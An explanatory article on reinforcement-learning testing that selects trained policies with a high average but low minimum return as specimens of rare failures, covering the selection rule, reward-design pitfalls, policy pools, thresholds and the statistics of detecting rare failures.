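# Selecting reinforcement learning policies with high average but low minimum reward to expose rare failures

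## Why a good average can hide rare failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated road or a room with a real robot. After each action it receives a number called the reward, which designers define so that better behaviour earns more. Training adjusts the agent until its actions earn a lot of reward. This produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Most policies today are neural networks. When a policy steers a physical or simulated system, engineers also call it a learned controller.

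Researchers mostly judge a policy by its average score over many trials. That is a reasonable thing to measure. But a policy can do very well in nearly every trial and still crash, fall over or get lost in a few, and if the disasters are rare enough the average hardly moves. One way to study such policies is to go looking for them: train many policies, run each one many times, and keep those with a high average and at least one terrible result. The policies that remain are specimens for study. (Someone choosing a policy to deploy would want close to the opposite.)

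### Episodes and returns

An episode is one run of the policy, from a start condition until the task ends or time runs out. The start condition is everything the tester can set beforehand. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to test such agents efficiently, gives as examples a parking layout, a humanoid robot's initial joint positions and the shape of a road. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also define a test case as a start condition, and they change nothing after the agent's first action.

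The return is the total reward over one episode. For an episode of T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, the return is G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Many training algorithms give less weight to later rewards, but testers commonly use the plain sum, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) do in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

A policy's return can vary between episodes because start conditions differ, the environment may contain chance events, and some policies choose their actions partly at random. The return distribution gives the probability of each return when start conditions and chance events are as likely as they are in the test. Rare episodes with very low returns make up its lower tail. The mean return is the average over the episodes the tester ran, and the minimum return is the lowest among them. A failure is an episode that breaks a stated criterion, such as a collision, a fall or a return below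 a fixed threshold. The failure rate is the probability that an episode drawn from the test distribution is a failure.

Standard training increases a policy's expected return, which is its average over all possible runs. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training algorithms therefore meet their requirements only in expectation and give no formal guarantee about what the policy does in use. A disaster with a tiny probability lowers the expected return only slightly, so training does little to prevent it. An average can also hide rare successes. Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026) observe in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two policies with the same mean reward can have very different chances of a rare, excellent run.

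### Two policies with one average

Suppose policy A returns 950 in every episode, while policy B returns 960 in 99% of episodes and −40 in the remaining 1%. The expected return of B is 0.99 × 960 + 0.01 × (−40) = 950.4 − 0.4 = 950, the same as A's.

Suppose a tester runs B for 100 episodes. The probability that none of them fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and B then averages 960 and looks better than A. The probability that exactly one fails is also about 37%, and B then averages 950, the same as A. B averages less than A only in the remaining 26% of cases, usually by 10 or 20 points, a gap few people would investigate.

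Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and picked the five best for each task. The policies for a given task differed only in the random seed that set their initial parameters. On the simpler task, where an agent must cross a two-dimensional world to a target without hitting obstacles, the five had success rates between 91% and 97% and no collisions in 100 random trials. The team then applied formal verification, a mathematical check of the network against every possible input of a given kind. For each of the five, they found at least one input on which the policy behaves unsafely.

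That result alone shows that bad inputs exist but not how often they occur, and an input that never occurs in practice would do no harm. However, the team also recorded collision rates for the five policies without any safety override, which ranged from 0.21% to 0.62%. If those are percentages of episodes, even the worst policy would get through 100 trials without a collision more than half the time.

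Tetteh and Fleming found large gaps between the average and the tail of a related quantity, safety cost. In their navigation tasks, the agent incurs this cost, which is separate from the reward, whenever it breaks a safety rule, and the total per episode should stay within a budget of 25. On one task, the policies from one training method had a mean cost of 20, but their worst 10% of episodes averaged 204. This is good evidence that an average can hide a tail, but weaker evidence about policies that perform well, because these policies had a mean return of about zero and were useless at the task.

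*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) reports average and minimum scores for policies that play Atari games. On Beam Rider, one policy averaged 878.7 points but scored only 44 in its worst game, while another averaged 772.3 and scored 396 in its worst game. Ranking the two by average score puts the first policy ahead despite its much lower minimum.

### The selection rule

Selection needs a pool of trained policies to choose from. Pools are easy to build because training is partly random, so a new seed gives a different policy. Researchers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at particular moments of training, and each checkpoint counts as a separate policy. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) built a pool of 780 policies for a small wheeled robot from three training algorithms, with 52 seeds per algorithm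 and five checkpoints per seed. They admitted only policies with a success rate of at least 96% in training. The team saw no reason to prefer any of these policies based on success rate, but verification then showed that some would drive into an obstacle even when another direction was free.

The rule itself is short. Run every policy in the pool for n episodes and write down the returns G₁ to Gₙ. Keep the policy if both of these hold:

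- (G₁ + … + Gₙ)/n ≥ m, so the mean return is at least m;
- min(G₁, …, Gₙ) ≤ f, so the minimum return is at most f.

The tester fixes m high enough to mean "good at the task" and f low enough to mean "something went badly wrong".

With n = 100, m = 900 and f = 0, Policy A passes the condition on the mean but never the condition on the minimum, since its worst episode returns 950, so the tester always discards it. Policy B passes both if one to six of its 100 episodes fail, which happens about 63% of the time. Seven or more failures would bring its mean below 900, but that almost never happens at a failure rate of 1%. The tester may therefore select Policy B in one test and discard it in another, purely by chance.

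Each failure in the 100 episodes lowers B's mean by 10 points, so a mean of at least 900 allows at most six failures, and a minimum of at most 0 requires at least one. Together, the two thresholds select a policy with this pattern of returns when it fails in one to six of the 100 episodes.

The rule of selecting policies with a high average but low minimum reward has no established name or recognised inventor. It combines two practices that testers already follow separately. The first is to require good average performance before looking for failures. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained each agent until it had succeeded in all of its last 100 training episodes, and only then searched for start conditions that would make it fail. The second is to report the worst score next to the average.

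Lin and colleagues come closest to selecting for both a high average and a low minimum reward. They wanted well-trained agents that still failed now and then, so they repeated training and random testing (running episodes from randomly drawn start conditions) until an agent failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 tests. The resulting agents failed 226 times on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 164 times on Lunar Lander (setting down a spacecraft), 56 times on Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car out of a valley) and 112 times on a humanoid walking task. This rule again sets a range for the number of failures, but a far narrower one, with a failure rate below half a percent.

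Their version counts failures directly, while the joint rule uses returns, which can matter when failure barely changes the return. In Mountain Car, the agent loses one point per step and fails if it needs more than 200 steps. A success after 199 steps returns −199, and an episode that has just run out of time returns almost the same, so no threshold on return will clearly separate the two. The joint rule works best where failure lowers the return sharply, as in Lunar Lander, where the agent loses 100 points for a crash.

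### What the selected policies are for

One reason to select a policy with a high average but low minimum reward is to study its failures. A policy that performs well and fails rarely has learned the task, so something specific is different about the few episodes in which it fails. Lin and colleagues mapped where failures fall among the possible start conditions of three tasks and found two patterns. Some failures clump in blocks, often where the task is plainly hardest, and those blocks appeared under several training algorithms. Others are isolated points that nobody would have guessed from the task. Engineers can also use failures to debug unsafe policies, and can feed the start conditions that caused them back into training, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) mention in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*.

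A policy that fails often is a poor subject for studying rare failures, because it has plainly not learned the task. The extreme case is an agent at the start of training, which acts at random and so fails often whatever the start condition. These early failures are useless as a guide to the finished agent's weak points, so Biagiola and Tonella left out the first 30% of training episodes when they picked past failures as starting points for their searches.

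Many faults of a half-trained policy also disappear with more training. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 start conditions from a parking agent's training log with the final policy. Of the recorded outcomes, 71 failures became passes and 20 passes became failures, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. An explanation of those 71 failures would therefore describe earlier versions of the policy rather than the final one.

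The rule also provides policies for testing failure-search methods, which choose start conditions to provoke a failure in few episodes. Evaluating such a method requires a policy that is known to fail. In one of the comparisons by Lin and colleagues, a method that generates test cases with a learned model found a failure in only one of 20 attempts on the Mountain Car agent. The other 19 attempts each ended after 100,000 tests without finding one. Random testing had already found 56 failures in the same agent, so the researchers could attribute the poor result to the method. If the agent had had no known failures, the result could have been mistaken for evidence that it was reliable.

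The main problem with a policy that never fails in testing is that it leaves no failures to examine, and its clean record alone can't show whether the policy is sound or the test was too short. One of the simulated humanoids that Uesato and colleagues tested at DeepMind fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training on 300,000. A run of 100 random episodes would catch that fault roughly one time in a thousand, so the joint rule would almost always pass this agent over. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the general point that empirical validation alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions.

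The remaining use of these policies is to demonstrate that a good benchmark average doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case. A single policy with a high mean reward and a very low minimum is enough to prove this. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, demonstrates it with agents that navigate simulated mazes about as well as people do on average. The team adjusted the maze layouts and found some where the agents never reached the goal. Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple, and other agents also failed in them, including agents with quite different network designs.

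Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, tested controllers that swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, a task where the best possible return is 0. Over 100 episodes, a large neural network averaged −149, and two short formulas distilled from such a network did somewhat worse, averaging −165 and −207. They then searched for the worst start conditions, using episodes of 1,000 steps (five times the usual length). Under the original simulator settings, the worst episode they report returned −426 for the network and −9,870 for a formula of the same kind. The formula's return works out to −9.87 per step, which is the reward for a pendulum that hangs straight down and never moves. Cyranka, Church and Lessard call mean return a potentially "deceptive metric".

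Even so, the average carries some information about failures. In tests of agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros., *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.7 between how often an agent failed and its mean reward, so agents with higher rewards tended to fail less. That correlation accounts for about half of the variation in failure frequency. It also covers agents at four stages of training, and mixing early and late stages makes the average look more informative, because weak agents tend to score badly and fail often. Among policies that all score well, the average is much less able to distinguish sound policies from those with a rare fault.

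## How to run the selection

Most of the work comes before any policy runs. The tester defines failure, gathers the pool, fixes the distribution of start conditions and sets the two thresholds. These choices come first because someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a definition under which a given policy failed. Every policy in the pool then runs for n selection episodes. The few that meet both thresholds run again on fresh confirmation episodes. In pseudocode:

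```
fix the failure test, the start distribution D, n, m and f
draw start conditions s_1 ... s_n from D, and random seeds z_1 ... z_n

for each policy p in the pool:
    for i = 1 ... n:
        run p from s_i with seed z_i, without changing p
        store p, s_i, z_i, the return G_i, whether the episode failed,
              and how it ended
    select p if  mean(G) >= m
            and  min(G) <= f
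            and  at least one episode with G_i <= f failed

for each selected policy p:
    draw fresh start conditions and seeds from D
    run p on them and store the same record
    report mean, minimum and failure rate from these episodes only
```

The third condition supplements the rule on mean and minimum because a very low return isn't always a sign that something went wrong.

### Defining failure apart from the return

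The failure test should refer to events in the task, such as a collision, a fall or a missed goal, because policies with similar average returns can fail at very different rates. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) tested a method that switches, step by step, between a learned policy and a hand-designed controller that reliably reaches the goal. In one task, a robot can earn extra reward by catching a moving treasure on the way to its goal. With one setting of the switch, the robot averaged a return of 34.3 and finished all 100 episodes at the goal. With a setting that relied more on the learned policy, it averaged nearly the same return, 34.0, but finished only 6 of 100 episodes at the goal.

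Sometimes a failure doesn't affect the reward at all. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks. The simulator calculates the reward at the end of each time step, so the reward doesn't reflect a break-in if the defender restores the machine within the same step. The team therefore counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step and used the larger number. Because this score doesn't depend on the training reward, they could use it to compare agents trained on different rewards. A selection pool that contains such agents also needs a common score.

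### How reward design moves the minimum

Early termination is a common source of trouble because a failure late in an episode barely lowers the total reward. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes simulated walking and running tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, some of which end early on a condition such as a fall. Suppose a walker earns 3 points per step. If it falls at step 100, it has about 300 points. If it falls at step 950, it has 2,850, which is 95% of a full score and too high for any sensible value of f to catch.

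*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in a comparison of successful and failing runs of closely related policies. The two runs usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. In a walking task, the misstep ended the episode. In a running task without early termination, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little, though it sometimes recovered. In both tasks, the return depended heavily on when the misstep came.

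If every step adds a cost, an early crash can look better than a harmless episode. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained policies on a physical cart-pole, a motor-driven cart on a rail that must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. They used costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. The cost is 0.01 for an ordinary step, almost zero for a step with the pole upright near the middle of the rail, and 0.05 for a step close to either end. Hitting an end adds a cost of 1 and stops the episode.

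A cart that keeps clear of the ends for all 400 steps but never raises the pole therefore has a total cost of 4. A cart that hits an end on its tenth step has a total cost below 1.5, so ranking by total cost rates the crash as the better episode.

Lange and colleagues instead reported the average cost per step, to allow for episodes of different lengths. The early crash then averages more than 0.1 per step, against 0.01 for the harmless failure. But a late crash still looks better than the harmless failure, because a policy that balances the pole well and hits the end on step 400 averages around 0.004 per step.

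If each step gives a negative reward, an agent that wanders harmlessly until the time limit may have the lowest return of all. The record should therefore show whether the time limit or an event in the task ended each episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same distinction for training, because the agent could have continued from the state where time ran out. A short limit can also hide failures that develop slowly, as it did for one of the cart-pole policies.

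Shaped rewards are extra rewards that guide the agent towards good behaviour so that it learns faster. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and found shaping in at least 13. Some of these rewards favour staying near the centre of the lane or penalise lane changes. A car that changes lanes to keep away from a pedestrian then scores lower than one that stays in its lane.

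The team also compared two imagined drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the team estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. With rewards like these, the episode with the lowest return could easily be one in which the car waited, while crashes with higher returns go unnoticed.

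Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping reward, and reporting the return under each. The selection should apply m and f to the true return. Their comparison of imagined drives is also worth copying. Before running anything, the tester can calculate the returns for a crash, for standing still and for a success, and check that the crash has the lowest.

### Building the pool

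Rahn and colleagues built a set of 600 policies from three algorithms, much as Amir and colleagues built their wheeled-robot pool, but they used 20 seeds per algorithm and ten evenly spaced checkpoints per seed.

Training with more seeds probably adds more variety than taking more checkpoints from each run. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of policies and blended their parameters in different proportions. Blends of two policies from the same run almost always still worked, but when the policies came from different runs, the return often collapsed at some proportions. They suggest that each run settles on its own family of behaviours. If so, ten checkpoints from one run may share a fault, which a tester could mistakenly count as ten separate discoveries.

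Using several algorithms also helps, because a pool from only the best-scoring one could leave out the policies with the most interesting failures. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the best algorithms by median performance are not always the most reliable.

Checkpoints should come from the part of training where the policy already performs well, which may not be the end. In the cart-pole experiment, the policy with the lowest average cost appeared after an average of 93 training episodes. Most policies from about episode 100 to 200 kept the pole up throughout their test. Most later policies let the pole regularly leave the upright zone, dropped it, or let the cart drift away from the middle of the rail.

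The tester also has to save the exact parameters of each policy, because even one more training step can change how the policy behaves. Rahn and colleagues applied single training updates to good policies and found that, for some of them, up to roughly 10% of the possible updates led to an unexpectedly poor return.

### Start conditions and randomness

Lange and colleagues could not fully control where their tests began, because each test started wherever the last training episode had left the cart and pole. The computation between episodes took longer as data accumulated, so the pole had more time to come to rest, and later policies probably faced harder starts. A few late policies also did very badly in their tests, mostly after starting close to an end of the rail. From other positions, they performed about as well as neighbouring policies. In a simulator, the tester can avoid this problem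 by drawing every policy's start conditions from one fixed distribution.

The next choice is whether all policies get the same start conditions. Let X and Y be the results of two policies under the same seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that using n shared seeds instead of independent ones lowers the variance of the estimated difference between the policies' mean results by 2·Cov(X, Y)/n. Sharing seeds therefore helps when the same seeds tend to be hard for both policies, makes no difference when their results are uncorrelated, and makes the comparison less precise when one policy tends to do badly where the other does well.

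In Sharma's simulated economy, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. But the seed also controlled training in that simulation, so the correlation between separately trained policies in a pool may be much lower.

Testing every policy on the same start conditions makes rare failures easier to miss because it covers fewer conditions. A pool of 50 policies with 100 episodes each covers 5,000 start conditions if every policy gets fresh ones, but only 100 if they share. If none of those 100 is difficult, every policy looks sound. Sharing suits a small pool, or a tester who wants to rank the policies, because it shows which start conditions make only one policy fail. Fresh start conditions are better for finding a wide range of failures in a large pool, and the tester can later run all the other policies on each condition that caused a failure. Using fresh start conditions means moving the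 second line of the pseudocode inside the loop.

Each policy should get the same number of episodes, because the minimum tends to fall as more episodes run. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) prefer a fixed number of steps for measuring how fast an agent learns. Here that would distort the result, because a policy that often crashes early would run more episodes and so have more chances at a low minimum.

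Many policies also act partly at random during training, to explore. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testers to freeze the policy and switch exploration off unless they want to evaluate random behaviour. With a 5% chance of a random action at each step, about 20 of the 400 actions in a cart-pole episode were random. This regularly made the pole fall, even with policies that balanced it for several minutes when exploration was off. A tester who left exploration on would have selected sound policies and studied failures caused by the random actions.

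Some policies, however, are meant to choose actions at random when deployed. Making them always take the most likely action creates a different policy, so the tester should leave the randomness on and record it.

### Setting the thresholds

In an invented example, a simulated delivery robot earns up to 1,000 points for progress towards its goal and loses 1 point per second, with a limit of 120 seconds. A collision deducts 1,000 points and ends the episode. Every episode with a collision therefore returns less than 0, and every successful delivery returns at least 880. The tester defines failure as a collision, sets m = 900 and f = 0, and runs six policies for 100 episodes each.

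| Policy | Mean return | Minimum return | Collisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 955 | 910 | 0 | Discard: no low return |
| P2 | 948 | −35 | 1 | Select |
| P3 | 931 | −60 | 3 | Select |
| P4 | 720 | −310 | 24 | Discard: mean too low |
| P5 | 905 | 140 | 0 | Discard: minimum above 0 |
| P6 | 926 | −20 | 0 | Discard: low return without a failure |

P6 meets both thresholds, but in its worst episode it drove in circles near the start until time ran out. That may be worth examining, but it isn't a collision. P5 got stuck behind a chair after covering a quarter of the distance. If the tester also cared about robots that never arrive, the failure test should have included them from the beginning, and f would have to be higher.

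Instead of relying only on fixed thresholds, a tester could rank the policies by the gap between mean and minimum reward, after using a threshold on the mean to remove policies that fail often. Without that threshold, P4 would rank first with a gap of 1,030, ahead of P3 with 991 and P2 with 983, even though it crashes in about a quarter of its episodes and its failures are therefore not rare.

Another option is to keep every policy unless another has both a higher mean and a lower minimum. P2 beats P5 and P6 on both measures, which leaves P1, P2, P3 and P4. This method needs no thresholds, but it always keeps the policy with the highest mean, here one that never failed, and the policy with the lowest minimum, here one that fails all the time. It is useful for shortlisting when nobody yet knows what a good return looks like. Fixed thresholds are better for the final choice, because adding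 a policy to the pool doesn't change the verdict on the others.

*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) proposes ranking policies for deployment by mean − α × spread, where the user picks α according to how much consistency matters. Adding the spread instead of subtracting it won't reliably find policies with rare failures if spread is measured by the paper's recommended median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the returns from their own median. Flageat and colleagues chose this measure because a few outliers barely affect it, but rare failures are outliers. For example, the earlier Policy B returns 960 in all but 1% of its episodes, so its median absolute deviation is 0.

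Many tasks have no obvious equivalent of 0 and 900. Rahn and colleagues used a threshold that adapts to each policy. They counted a return as a failure if it was less than half the policy's most common return, which they found by sorting the returns into 100 bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one. This rule works across tasks with very different scores, but only if returns are positive. On the pendulum task of Cyranka, Church and Lessard, a typical return is −150 and half of that is −75, so the rule would count a typical return as a failure.

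A more general method is to set f and m using episodes that are clearly failures or successes. The tester works out the return of a typical failure and of an acceptable success, then sets f just above the failure's return and m a little below the success's. Where the returns of failures and successes overlap, as in Mountain Car, the tester should count failures directly.

Setting m relative to the pool is riskier because the best policies of a mediocre run can still be mediocre, so m needs some outside standard. Malaniya and colleagues divided the range of returns within each training run into three equal bands and took one checkpoint from each. On a pendulum task, their policy from the top band had a mean return of −341 and reached the goal in 77 of 100 episodes. The hand-designed controller had a slightly worse mean, −373, but reached the goal every time.

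### Confirming and replaying the failures

P2 and P3 now run for 1,000 fresh episodes each. Suppose P2 collides in 4 of them, with a mean reward of 954, and P3 in 28, with a mean reward of 933. The tester confirms both as specimens and reports failure rates of 0.4% and 2.8%. The original 100 episodes don't count towards these rates, because the tester picked the policies for failing in them.

The same problem arises when researchers choose training settings. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that, on one task, the best settings found on one group of seeds performed more than four times worse on new seeds.

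The tester has to be able to reproduce a failure to study it, so the record of each episode should include the saved policy, the start condition, the seed and the simulator version. If the policy samples its actions, the tester also needs its random draws. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a software framework for robots, treats such a policy as a fixed function of two inputs, the observation and a stream of random numbers. Saving that stream, or the seed that generates it, is then enough to repeat the policy's choices.

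A replay may still not match the original episode exactly. *Retriever* notes that graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. In a task where tiny differences grow quickly, the failure may not reappear. It is therefore safer to store the full sequence of observations and actions for every failed episode as well. On a physical machine, where nobody can repeat the start exactly, that sequence may be the only record of the failure.

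### Choosing candidates on a physical cart-pole

Lange and colleagues were looking for the best policy, but their procedure has the same two stages. They did five training runs of 500 episodes each. After each episode, they tested the current policy once, with exploration off, for up to 400 steps (20 seconds). They picked five candidates from the fifth run: the policy with the lowest average cost, saved after episode 74, and four later ones that also had low cost and balanced steadily. They ran each candidate five more times, for up to 4,800 steps (four minutes), starting from random positions with the pole almost at rest.

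These longer runs took at most 100 minutes in total. Testing each of the first 200 policies this way would have taken up to 67 hours, so on real hardware it makes sense to test every policy briefly and only a few at length.

The table gives averages over the five long runs. "Upright" means within 10 degrees of vertical.

| Saved after episode | Steps until first upright | Steps until upright for good | Average deviation once settled |
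|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 1.68° |
| 105 | 70.4 | 844.8 | 1.48° |
| 134 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 1.24° |
| 160 | 76.2 | 91.0 | 1.23° |
| 206 | 71.4 | 77.8 | 1.27° |

Policy 105 had looked fine in its 20-second test. In the long runs it raised the pole as quickly as policy 74, but in several of them it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it. Only the third column shows these drops. The average deviation leaves them out and looks good because the measurement starts after the pole has settled for the last time.

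Lange and colleagues chose policy 134, which settled fastest and was among the steadiest. Someone studying rare failures would choose policy 105 instead. Policy 206 is harder to judge because a single bad trial raised its settling time. Lange and colleagues thought this might have been chance, and five runs are too few to tell.

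## How many episodes it takes, and what the minimum measures

Five long runs were too few to tell whether policy 206 had a fault or was unlucky once. The number of runs needed grows quickly as failures become rarer.

### The chance of seeing a failure

If a policy's failure rate is p, then n independent episodes will include no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

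| Failure rate | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 29,956 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or close to 3/p for small p. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of missing a one-in-1,000 fault, and it takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of catching it. For the simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes, Uesato and colleagues put the number needed at over 300,000.

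These numbers hold only if the episodes are independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing policies whose inner workings the tester can't see, lists the requirements for independence in a simulator. Each episode needs its own randomly drawn start condition and its own random noise, and the reset must carry nothing over from the previous episode.

Repeated start conditions break the first requirement. If a tester runs each of 100 start conditions ten times, and neither the policy nor the simulator involves any chance, the 1,000 episodes contain only 100 different ones. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, includes an extreme case. Its dishwasher-closing task always starts from the same state. Two AI coding agents wrote six control programs for this task under the main test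 conditions, and the programs had to behave identically on every rerun. Each program's 100 episodes were in effect one episode repeated 100 times, so two programs scored 0% and four scored 100%.

### What a clean record proves

A tester who has seen no failures in n episodes can use the same formula to put an upper bound on the failure rate p. The bound is the value of p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing n episodes without a failure. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

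Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial has a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for that case. The approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as a regulatory requirement in drug safety.

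For 100 clean episodes the limit is 2.95%. The delivery robot policy P1 could therefore have a collision rate slightly above the 2.8% later confirmed for P3, despite its clean record. A policy with P2's confirmed rate of 0.4% would complete 100 episodes without a collision 67% of the time, so P1's clean record is weak evidence that it is safer than P2.

The 95% confidence level applies to each policy's limit separately, so the chance that at least one limit is wrong grows with the number of policies tested. If 50 policies all have no failures, the tester can keep the overall risk of error at 5% by allowing each policy only 0.1%, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 6.9/n. GS and colleagues made a similar correction because they tested each policy under nine levels of noise. For a policy with no failures in 10,000 episodes, their upper limit at 90% confidence was about 0.04%, roughly twice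 what it would have been for a single noise level.

The same reasoning works when some episodes fail. The upper limit is then the rate at which k failures or fewer would have only a 5% chance, or whatever chance of error the tester accepts. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. GS and colleagues calculated how many episodes it takes to show, at 90% confidence, that a failure rate is below 5%:

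| Failures seen | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

One suggestion is to add episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves work, but a tester who checks for a pass after every extension gives a bad policy several chances. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 9.9% chance of getting through the first 45 without a failure. If it fails once in those 45, the tester might extend the run to 77 episodes and pass the policy if it doesn't fail again. That one extension raises the policy's overall chance of passing to 14.5%. Fixing the number of episodes beforehand avoids the problem.

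### Why minima from different tests don't compare

Suppose a tester runs a policy for 100 episodes and then adds 900 more. The minimum return can only stay the same or fall, because the first 100 episodes still count. As more episodes are added, it can keep falling until it reaches the lowest return the policy can get, while the mean can move in either direction but gradually stabilizes.

Let F(x) be the probability that an episode returns x or less. The probability that the minimum of n episodes is x or less is then 1 − (1 − F(x))ⁿ, which is the earlier formula with F(x) in place of p. If no two returns are equal, each of n + 1 episodes is equally likely to be the lowest, so the next episode after n has a 1 in n + 1 chance of setting a new minimum. The minimum of 100 episodes is therefore roughly the cutoff for the worst 1% of returns, while the minimum of 1,000 is roughly the cutoff for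 the worst 0.1%, so the two are not directly comparable.

Testing checkpoints for different numbers of episodes can make a fault seem to disappear. Suppose an engineer tests an old checkpoint for 1,000 episodes and a new one for 100, and both fail once in 1,000 episodes on average. There is a 57% chance that only the old one fails in the test, and the engineer may then conclude that further training removed the fault. It is fairer to split the old checkpoint's 1,000 returns into ten blocks of 100 and compare the average of the ten minima with the new checkpoint's minimum.

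If all failures have about the same return, the minimum barely falls after the first failure. Policy B's minimum is −40 whether it failed once or 50 times.

### The band of failure rates

The thresholds used earlier allowed Policy B between one and six failures in 100 episodes. More generally, if a policy returns g in a normal episode and b in a failure, its mean return over n episodes with k failures is g − (g − b) × k/n. This is at least m when k/n ≤ (g − m)/(g − b).

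For Policy B, with m = 950, the right-hand side is 10/1,000. B therefore passes a 1,000-episode test if it fails between one and ten times. A policy with these returns has an expected return of 950 or more only if its true failure rate is at most 1%. The test has at least a 95% chance of including a failure only if that rate is about 0.3% or higher.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of a mean of 950 or more | Chance of both |
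|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | about 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 63% | about 100% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 95% | about 100% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | about 100% | 58% | 58% |
| 1.5% | about 100% | 12% | 12% |
| 2% | about 100% | 1% | 1% |

The upper edge is inexact because the mean has a sampling error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula for its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the returns and n is the number of episodes. At a failure rate of 1%, s is about 99.5 points for Policy B, so the standard error is about 3 points after 1,000 episodes and 10 points after 100. Three failures in a test of 1,000 episodes also lower the mean by 3 points, which is why some policies above the 1% limit pass and some below it don't.

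Testers often report the mean with an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side, but this interval can be badly wrong when failures are rare. If Policy B completes 100 episodes without failing, s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, 10 points above the true mean.

GS and colleagues use a limit that doesn't depend on s, known as Hoeffding's bound. It needs only the lowest and highest possible returns, L and H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no lower than

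sample mean − (H − L) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For Policy B, with 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 39 points below the sample mean, which is too loose to tell whether B's true mean is 960 or 950. The bounds in the paper's own results were looser still. On one navigation task, a policy had a mean return of 21.7 over 10,000 episodes and a lower bound of −278. That 300-point gap implies an assumed range of 20,000 between the worst and best possible returns.

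The tester can move the two edges of the band separately. Raising n from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the bottom edge, the failure rate that the test catches with 95% probability, from 0.3% to 0.03% and leaves the upper edge at 1%. Raising m lowers the upper edge, but can leave no failure rates in the band. With n = 100 and m = 955, a single failure brings Policy B's mean down to 950, so no policy with these returns can meet both thresholds.

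The band also depends on how well a policy does when it doesn't fail. A policy that normally returns 990 can fail in 3.9% of its episodes, nearly four times the rate allowed for Policy B, and still average 950. A tester who wants the same band for every policy should count failures directly, as Lin and colleagues did.

### The luck of selection

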